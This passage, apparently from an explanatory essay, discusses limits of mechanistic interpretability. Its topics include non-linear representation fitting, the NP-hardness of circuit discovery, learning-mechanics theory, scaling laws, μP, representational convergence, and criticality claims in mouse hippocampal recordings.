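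Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if transformations are unrestricted, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, under a few further assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that every possible output can be produced by some setting of each layer's activations. The network must also have enough room to lay out the algorithm's variables in the right order. The proof covers swaps between activations that actual inputs can produce, which are the swaps researchers normally use.

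The theorem holds because a complicated enough transformation can identify the input from the activations and then make every swap produce the output the algorithm requires. The transformation is in effect an enormous lookup table, and the researchers then attribute its computation to the network.

The theorem does not apply to the small network above because that network loses information. The input pairs 0, 0 and 1, 1 both leave h1 and h2 at 0, so no transformation of these units can match them to an algorithm that begins by storing x1. Sutter and colleagues argue that language models lose very little information in this way, and prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly lose none if their numbers have unlimited precision.

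They also tested how easily such transformations can be learned. One of their tasks was to complete sentences like the one about Anna, Tom and the keys. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was the first or second person named. With a flexible transformation, the algorithm fitted language models with random weights perfectly, and it also fitted small trained models that could not do the task. The theorem assumes that the network gets the answers right, so it does not cover these cases. The practical problem is therefore worse than the theorem alone implies.

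Some attempts failed. In the task of comparing two pairs of inputs, an algorithm that begins by copying the first input stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy, probably because the transformation was not powerful enough. In the sentence task, a transformation trained on one set of names did badly on another. That failure suggests requiring the fit to carry over to cases unlike those used to find it. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that the choice of translation is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction.

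The usual fix is to allow only linear transformations, such as rotations. For a model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of the linear fit rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible transformation fitted almost perfectly from the start. The linear fit therefore seems to be better evidence about the model, though Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify that intuition. Linear fits also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so the transformation may have learned part of the task itself.

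*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear transformations can mislead too. In one test, a flexible linear transformation found a pathway by which the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Allowing only rotations avoids some of these errors but fails on tasks where the model stores information in a more complicated way. Restricting the transformation also doesn't guarantee a single answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that several translations can connect the same network and algorithm.

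Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has one underlying explanation, given by its internal computations, and that a faithful account must match the model's activations at each layer as well as its outputs. This sensible requirement would rule out an account that gets the right answer by the wrong steps. However, comparing a step described in words with a list of activations requires choosing a translation between them, so applying the requirement depends on solving the problem that Sutter and colleagues identified.

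### Searching for the smallest circuit

Even if everyone agreed on what a good explanation is, finding it could take too long. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied this problem for networks made of simple layers of units in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. Among other things, they asked whether a network contains a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the whole network on one particular input.

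Researchers can easily check a proposed circuit by running it, but finding one by brute force is hard because there are about 1.4 billion billion ways to choose just 10 units out of 300. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is *NP-hard*. This means that any method that solved every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, such as its square or cube, could also be used to solve thousands of famous problems that nobody knows how to solve that quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

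The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and for the kinds of approximation Adolfi and colleagues considered. For example, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest one. Requiring the circuit to match the network on every possible input makes the problem harder, because even checking a candidate may then be impractical. A network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10^30 possible input combinations. According to Adolfi and colleagues, this partly explains why circuits that pass testing can turn out to be wrong on other inputs.

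Some easier questions are still useful. One fast method finds units that respond to one given set of inputs and not to another. Another finds a circuit that works on a given input, together with one unit that the circuit can't do without. This method puts the 300 units in any order and deletes the first half. If the output stays the same, it deletes half of the remaining units, and if the output changes, it restores half of the units it last deleted. As long as deleting everything changes the output, about nine tests find a unit whose removal from the remaining circuit changes the output. The circuit may also contain many units that do nothing.

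Adolfi and colleagues think popular methods such as ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, mostly solve this easier problem. In the XOR network, deleting units one at a time gives different results depending on the order. If we try deleting the units in the order h1, h2, h3, h4, and restore any whose removal changes an answer, h3 and h4 remain. The order h3, h4, h1, h2 leaves h1 and h2. The order h4, h3, h2, h1 leaves three units, although one of them has become unnecessary.

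A proof of NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and trained networks may be much easier. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that even training a network with three units is NP-hard, yet companies now train networks with billions of weights. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes the problem easier, but think the experiments so far suggest otherwise, partly because different methods find different circuits. That evidence is ambiguous, because methods would also disagree if a network contained several good circuits that were all easy to find, as the XOR network does.

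In an earlier paper, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) apply the same kind of reasoning to brains. They argue that explaining a mind from its neural circuits is intractable and can't be approximated, even with many other obstacles removed. Their proofs show that unlimited recordings would not guarantee an explanation. Because the proofs treat brains as abstract networks, they do not establish that any actual brain is a hard case.

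### Why physics copes

Physicists also have several descriptions of the same system. They can calculate a planet's orbit from the forces on it or by finding the path that makes a quantity called the action stationary, usually a minimum. They accept both descriptions because they can derive each from the other and both give the same orbits. The readings of h1 as "x but not y" or "if x, then y" are alternatives of this kind. The two XOR circuits, however, make different predictions, and further experiments can show where each goes wrong.

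Hard calculations seldom stop physicists either, partly because physicists can often change the question. A spin glass is a disordered magnet in which some neighbouring atoms tend to point in the same direction and others in opposite directions. In 1982 Francisco Barahona proved that finding the lowest-energy arrangement of a three-dimensional spin glass is NP-hard. By then Giorgio Parisi had worked out the typical lowest energy in a simplified model with very many atoms, without finding the lowest-energy arrangement for any particular magnet. People who want to know why a network gave one particular answer are less able to ask about averages instead.

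Physicists could also translate the positions and velocities of the air molecules in a room so strangely that the air would appear to carry out almost any calculation. Nobody takes the resulting variables seriously, because conservation laws explain why density, momentum and energy are the right ones to follow, and tests on new flows confirm it. Networks have no comparable principle. Researchers instead choose variables by assuming that networks store information in linear directions, but this assumption rests on experience with particular models, and some models seem to violate it.

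Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation must be unique, or whether it is enough that each explanation lets people predict and control the network. Prediction and control are a reasonable standard when the explanations give the same answers for everything people want to do with the network. This standard is also stricter than it sounds, because both two-unit XOR circuits fail it once someone deletes units.

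Researchers could also require an explanation to pass several different tests. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component performs, then predicting which other quantities should change and which should stay the same when someone alters it. They also suggest looking for what remains constant across networks trained separately on the same task. Such tests would expose many lookup tables and accidental circuits, and they are fairly easy to run on artificial networks, but more than one explanation might still pass them all.

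Much of the non-uniqueness that Méloux and colleagues found therefore comes from flaws in the criteria, and better experiments can reduce it. The hardness results describe a computational limit, but it mainly affects people who need the smallest circuit or a guarantee for every input. An engineer can use a circuit with a few unnecessary parts. Sutter and colleagues' result is the clearest case of a conceptual limit. They had every activation and could make any intervention, and their flexible transformations achieved a perfect score. They still could not tell whether the algorithm was in the network or in the transformations, because nobody has a theory of how networks store information that would determine which transformations to allow.

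## Attempts at laws of neural networks like the laws of physics

Simon and colleagues hope to build a theory of neural networks, which they call *learning mechanics*, that deals mainly with training. It might explain how networks store information by describing how they acquire it. The theory would predict averages over many weights and examples, much as the physics of gases does for molecules. Researchers can inspect everything that goes into training, including the data and the learning rule, so Simon and colleagues describe the central challenge as "not opacity, but complexity". If they are right, progress depends on finding the right quantities to track.

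They offer five lines of evidence. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. Networks become easier to describe when they are very wide or very deep, as a gas does when it contains very many molecules. A few measured totals follow simple laws. Theorists can separate the effects of different *hyperparameters*, the settings people choose before training. And networks with different designs often end up alike.

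*Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic response to their paper, calls deep learning "the opposite of physics", because physicists usually find special cases before general laws, whereas people wrote the rules of training themselves. Fluid flow is an exception in physics, since physicists had its general equations for nearly 60 years before Prandtl found a way to use them for drag.

### A training process that people can solve

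The simplest example is a network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Training should bring the product u = ab to some target s. *Gradient descent* changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and if the error is ½(s − ab)², the weights change at the rates

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

If a and b start out equal, it follows that

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

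So u grows slowly while it is small, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches s. Starting from 0.001, it gets halfway to a target of 3 after 1.3 units of time, but takes 3.5 units to get halfway to a target of 1. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that larger networks without relus can split into many independent pairs like this one, each learning one pattern in the data. Such a network learns the patterns one after another, strongest first. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones.

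Training also has conservation laws. In the example, a² and b² both change at the rate 2ab(s − ab), so a² − b² stays constant. Ordinary networks have similar conserved quantities, because doubling the weights in one layer and halving them in the next often leaves the output unchanged. But these quantities are less useful for explaining networks than momentum is for explaining air. A network can have the same a² − b² whether ab is right or wrong, so we can't use it to determine what the network has learned.

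Another regularity involves a specific number, the curvature at which training becomes unstable. Suppose the error is ½kw², where w is a weight and k is the curvature, and each step subtracts the *learning rate* η times the slope from the weight. Every step then multiplies w by 1 − ηk. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 15 multiplies w by −0.5, so it shrinks towards its best value of zero, but a curvature of 25 multiplies it by −1.5, so it moves further away each time. The boundary is 2/η, which is 20 here. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that as networks train, their largest curvature tends to rise to about 2/η and stay there. Theorists can now largely explain why it stops rising at that point, but not why it rises in realistic networks.

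### Scaling laws

A *scaling law* relates a network's loss, or average error, to its size, the amount of training data or the amount of computation. For a language model, the loss is the average surprisal of the next token. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported that it follows a power law over a wide range. A common form of the law for size is

L(N) = E + A/N^α

where N is the number of parameters and E is the loss that would remain however large the network became. Researchers fit E, A and α to measurements.

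With the invented values E = 1.5 bits, A = 10 and α = 0.1, the loss is 3.085 bits with 100 million parameters, 2.759 with 1 billion and 2.500 with 10 billion. The two drops are 0.326 and 0.259, so each tenfold increase in size reduces the loss by about 0.794 times as much as the one before. Someone who had trained only these three networks could predict that the loss would drop by another 0.206 bits, to 2.294, with 100 billion parameters. Halving the part of the loss above 1.5 bits would take about 1,000 times as many parameters.

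This is the kind of rough prediction engineers make about wings, and people can make it without a computer. But they learn little else from it. A drop from 2.500 to 2.294 bits means the probability the model typically gives the right token rises from 18 to 20 per cent. It doesn't show whether the larger model has learned to add or to rhyme.

Kolmogorov derived the exponents of his turbulence theory by comparing units. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet reliably predict the scaling exponent α from the data and the network's design, and the measured values don't seem to be simple fractions. Scaling laws are therefore more like Prandtl's formula for turbulent friction, which is based on measurements in pipes. Simon and colleagues point out that Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Boyle's law of gases also began as regularities that nobody could derive.

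In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed, as one possible explanation, that a network learns many separate skills, starting with those needed most often in the data. If the loss from lacking the kth most common skill is proportional to 1/k^1.1, then the total loss from all skills after the nth is roughly proportional to 1/n^0.1, which is the power law in the example. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* explains that, on this view, a smooth loss curve could be the sum of many small jumps, each occurring when the network abruptly learns something. The total would be easy to predict because doing so wouldn't require knowing which skill comes next.

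### Tuning a small network for a large one

Training takes too long if the learning rate is too low and becomes unstable if it is too high. With the usual settings, the best learning rate falls as networks get wider, with more units in each layer, so people would have to search for it again at full size, where each attempt is very expensive.

In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu published the *Maximal Update Parameterization*, or μP, a set of rules that largely avoids this. Popular training methods change every weight by roughly η, the learning rate, at each step. If a unit has n inputs, each about 1 in size, and all the weight changes push it in the same direction, the sum it computes changes by about η × n. With η = 0.001, this is 0.1 for a unit with 100 inputs but 10 for a unit with 10,000. Dividing the learning rate by 100 brings the wider unit's change back to 0.1. μP therefore makes the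 learning rate for such weights proportional to 1/n, and has related rules for the starting weights and the last layer.

People can then tune a small network and use the result for a large one. Yang and colleagues trained transformers of several widths on the same text. The best learning rate fell as width increased under the usual settings, but hardly changed under μP after they accounted for the 1/n factor.

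This is similar to testing a model aircraft in a wind tunnel. Engineers can test a quarter-size wing if they raise the speed until its Reynolds number matches that of the real wing. With μP, people keep η × n the same. But the wind tunnel test gives engineers the lift coefficient of the full-size wing, whereas μP gives only a good value of η, so people still have to train the large network to find out what it can do. The reasoning behind μP is also exact only for infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths.

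*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that the changes soon stop pushing in the same direction, which is a more serious problem. If their directions were random, they would mostly cancel, and the unit's sum would change by only about η × √n. At the learning rates that μP prescribes, that is 0.01 for the unit with 100 inputs and 0.001 for the unit with 10,000, so the wider network would learn too slowly. In the paper's tests on language models with about a billion parameters, *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, made up for the slower learning if it was not reduced along with the learning rate. The weights then settle at a smaller size, so small changes are larger relative to them.

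μP worked in practice partly because of a setting its theory had not included. This resembles an engineer's mistake of leaving viscosity out of the quantities that affect drag.

### What similar networks have in common

Physicists can use one theory for air and water because the two behave alike at large scales. Different neural networks may also behave alike. Image generators with quite different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis* that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even if some process images and others text.

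Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested this on 204 pairs of vision and language networks, using 1,024 captioned images. They compared global measures, which depend on the overall arrangement of all the items, with local measures, which depend only on which items are closest to each other. For example, if a vision network places ten photographs nearest to a picture of a beach, and a language network places the captions of three of them among the ten nearest to the beach's caption, the overlap is 0.3.

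Large networks can score highly on global measures by chance. The global scores of unrelated networks rise with the number of units, whereas the expected overlap between their neighbours is 10/1,023, or about 1 per cent, whatever their size. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, so deeper networks, which have more pairs of layers, have more chances to score highly.

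Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items, so that images no longer matched their captions, and measuring the scores again. If s is the real score and τ is a level that only 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. Suppose two small networks score 0.44 with a τ of 0.3, and two large ones score 0.6 with a τ of 0.5. Both pairs have a corrected score of 0.2, so the apparent gain from size disappears.

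Something similar happened to the real global scores. After the correction, the correlation between a common global measure and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks increasingly agree on which items are near each other, but not on how near. They see this as a refinement of the original hypothesis.

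*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) argues that this comparison confused scale with distance. It introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances and is based, roughly, on which links would connect all the items. Networks also converge by this measure.

Everyone in this dispute could read every activation but they disagreed about what to compare, so the problem is conceptual, though they seem to be making progress on it. Even full agreement about neighbours would leave a lot unexplained, because two networks could both place wolves close to dogs and still use different steps to tell them apart.

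### Short rules and long results

Simple laws of training would not guarantee a simple trained network. Lillicrap and Kording argue that the rules that build a network are short, but what it learns may have no short description. In Go, they say, the useful rules have a heavy tail, meaning that after someone learns any small number of them, the rest still contain a lot of information about how to play better. A network that plays well has to reflect all this information, and one that could also recognise objects would presumably be even harder to summarise.

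Lillicrap and Kording, writing in 2019, support this with rough estimates of what people know. People can recognise about 30,000 kinds of object and may know megabytes of information about each. At the time, researchers could not easily compress a photograph-classifying network to fewer than about 100,000 parameters, and the compressed versions were no easier to understand.

Suppose a network correctly answers a million unrelated yes-or-no questions. There are 2^1,000,000 possible sets of answers, and a complete description of the network has to specify which set it gives. In any vocabulary, nearly all of these sets take about a million bits to describe.

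Air doesn't have this problem, because collisions quickly erase almost everything about where a molecule has been. An engineer needs only the shape of the wing and a few facts about the oncoming air. Training does the reverse. If a single unit without a relu starts with weights of zero, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of the current example, so the final weights are

w = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₘxₘ

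where x₁ to xₘ are the training examples, each written as a list of numbers, and the multiples c₁ to cₘ depend on the unit's errors. Every example on which the unit made an error leaves a trace. If the examples are noisy copies of one pattern, the noise largely cancels and the weights have a short description. If they contain a million unrelated facts, the weights have to preserve the differences between them.

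Go is an odd example of this, however. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero by having it play against itself, starting with only the rules. The rules, the training program and its random numbers therefore determine the weights, and all three have a short description. Go may have no short strategy that a person can use, but that is because of the amount of computation involved, whereas the difficulty with balloons and clowns is that the facts are arbitrary.

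The method for using a long list of facts can also be short. A telephone directory is incompressible, but anyone can explain how to look up a number in it. If a language model keeps its facts separate from its procedures, people could understand the procedures without being able to summarise the facts. A network with 200,000 weights can do modular addition by a short procedure, but that task involves no arbitrary facts, so it doesn't show whether larger models keep facts and procedures separate.

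A similar count supports Lillicrap and Kording's advice to study how brains learn and develop. The human genome holds at most 6 billion bits, while a brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so genes can't specify each connection separately. The rules for growing and changing a brain should therefore be much shorter than a description of an adult brain.

Simon and colleagues reply to a related objection that people need both a theory of learning and a theory of data. Some regularities in data are well known but still very coarse, such as Zipf's law, by which the second most common word in a text appears about half as often as the most common one. In a comment on *Quick paper review*, a critical post about learning mechanics, a reader points out that writing Ruby code is obviously closer to writing Python code than to designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to work this out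 from the loss on each task. The post's author doubts that an adequate theory of data has to exist at all.

### Averaging over real neurons

Physicists have also looked for laws in recordings from brains. Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues (2018), in *Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons*, applied renormalization to recordings from a mouse's hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. In a fluid or a magnet, physicists average over neighbouring parts because forces act mainly at short range. But neurons can connect over long distances, so researchers treat neurons as neighbours if their activity is strongly correlated, as *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) explains. They add the activity of the two most correlated neurons, then of the most correlated two that remain, and so on until all are in pairs. They then combine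 the pairs in the same way.

The distribution of the sums approached a fixed shape, different from the bell curve that independent neurons would produce. Several quantities also followed power laws as the groups grew a hundredfold. Magnets behave similarly at the critical temperature, where they lose their magnetism. Meshulam and colleagues suggested that the neurons' collective behaviour, like that of magnets, might have a simple description that doesn't depend on most of the details of individual cells.

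Critics found more ordinary ways to produce such patterns. *Signatures of criticality arise in simple neural population models with correlations* (2016) had already shown that one common sign of criticality appears whenever neurons have a positive average correlation that doesn't depend on how many of them one records. A short calculation shows roughly why. If K neurons each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their total activity is

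K + K(K − 1)ρ

With ρ = 0.05, the variance per neuron is 1.45 for 10 neurons, 5.95 for 100 and about 51 for 1,000. A weak influence shared by all the neurons is enough to cause this increase, even though it looks like the growing fluctuations of a magnet near its critical temperature.

*Latent dynamical variables produce signatures of spatiotemporal criticality in large biological systems* (2020) then reproduced the power laws and the fixed shape from the mouse. Its simulated neurons responded to a few slowly changing shared inputs and did not interact to reach a critical point. The paper argues that the same patterns would appear in any system, including a social one, whose parts are seldom active and respond to several shared influences. *Neural criticality from effective latent variables* (2023) extends this argument to neural "avalanches", bursts of activity whose sizes follow power laws.

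*Quasi-universal scaling in mouse-brain neuronal activity stems from edge-of-instability critical dynamics* (2021) defends the original idea. It attributes the scaling to networks operating close to the point where their activity would become unstable, but accepts that outside inputs may also affect the exponents. Recordings alone may not settle the dispute, because both mechanisms can produce similar power laws. Changing the shared inputs while holding the connections fixed would be a better test.

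If the critics are right, a short description may still exist, but it would be a list of the shared influences, such as the animal's speed or alertness, rather than a set of exponents. That list would probably be more useful to a neuroscientist, who can't learn what this particular hippocampus is computing from exponents that many different systems share.

### Totals and single answers

*Quick paper review* makes a similar objection to learning mechanics, saying it offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network". A perfect scaling law would predict a model's loss, but it wouldn't explain why the model answered "Austin" to a question about Dallas. The post also finds few practical uses for the theory apart from μP, and says people could have found μP by experiment or with much simpler models.

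Simon and colleagues largely accept the limit on what their theory can explain. They want learning mechanics to be the physics of networks, mechanistic interpretability to be the biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals to be the psychology. They compare this division to Marr's levels. They think learning mechanics can help mechanistic interpretability by explaining how features and circuits form during training, as evolution explains how organs came about.

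Interpretability researchers usually assume that features are directions, that few features are active at once, and that each computation takes place in a limited part of the network, but they lack a principle that would justify these assumptions. Simon and colleagues hope to derive the conditions under which the assumptions hold from the data and the training process. If they succeed, researchers would have a reason to reject the complicated transformations that let Sutter and colleagues fit almost any algorithm to a network. A theory of averages would then also help explain single answers, by establishing which variables to use when tracing them. Theorists have derived such results only for simplified networks, and Simon and colleagues still list a formal definition of a feature as an open problem.
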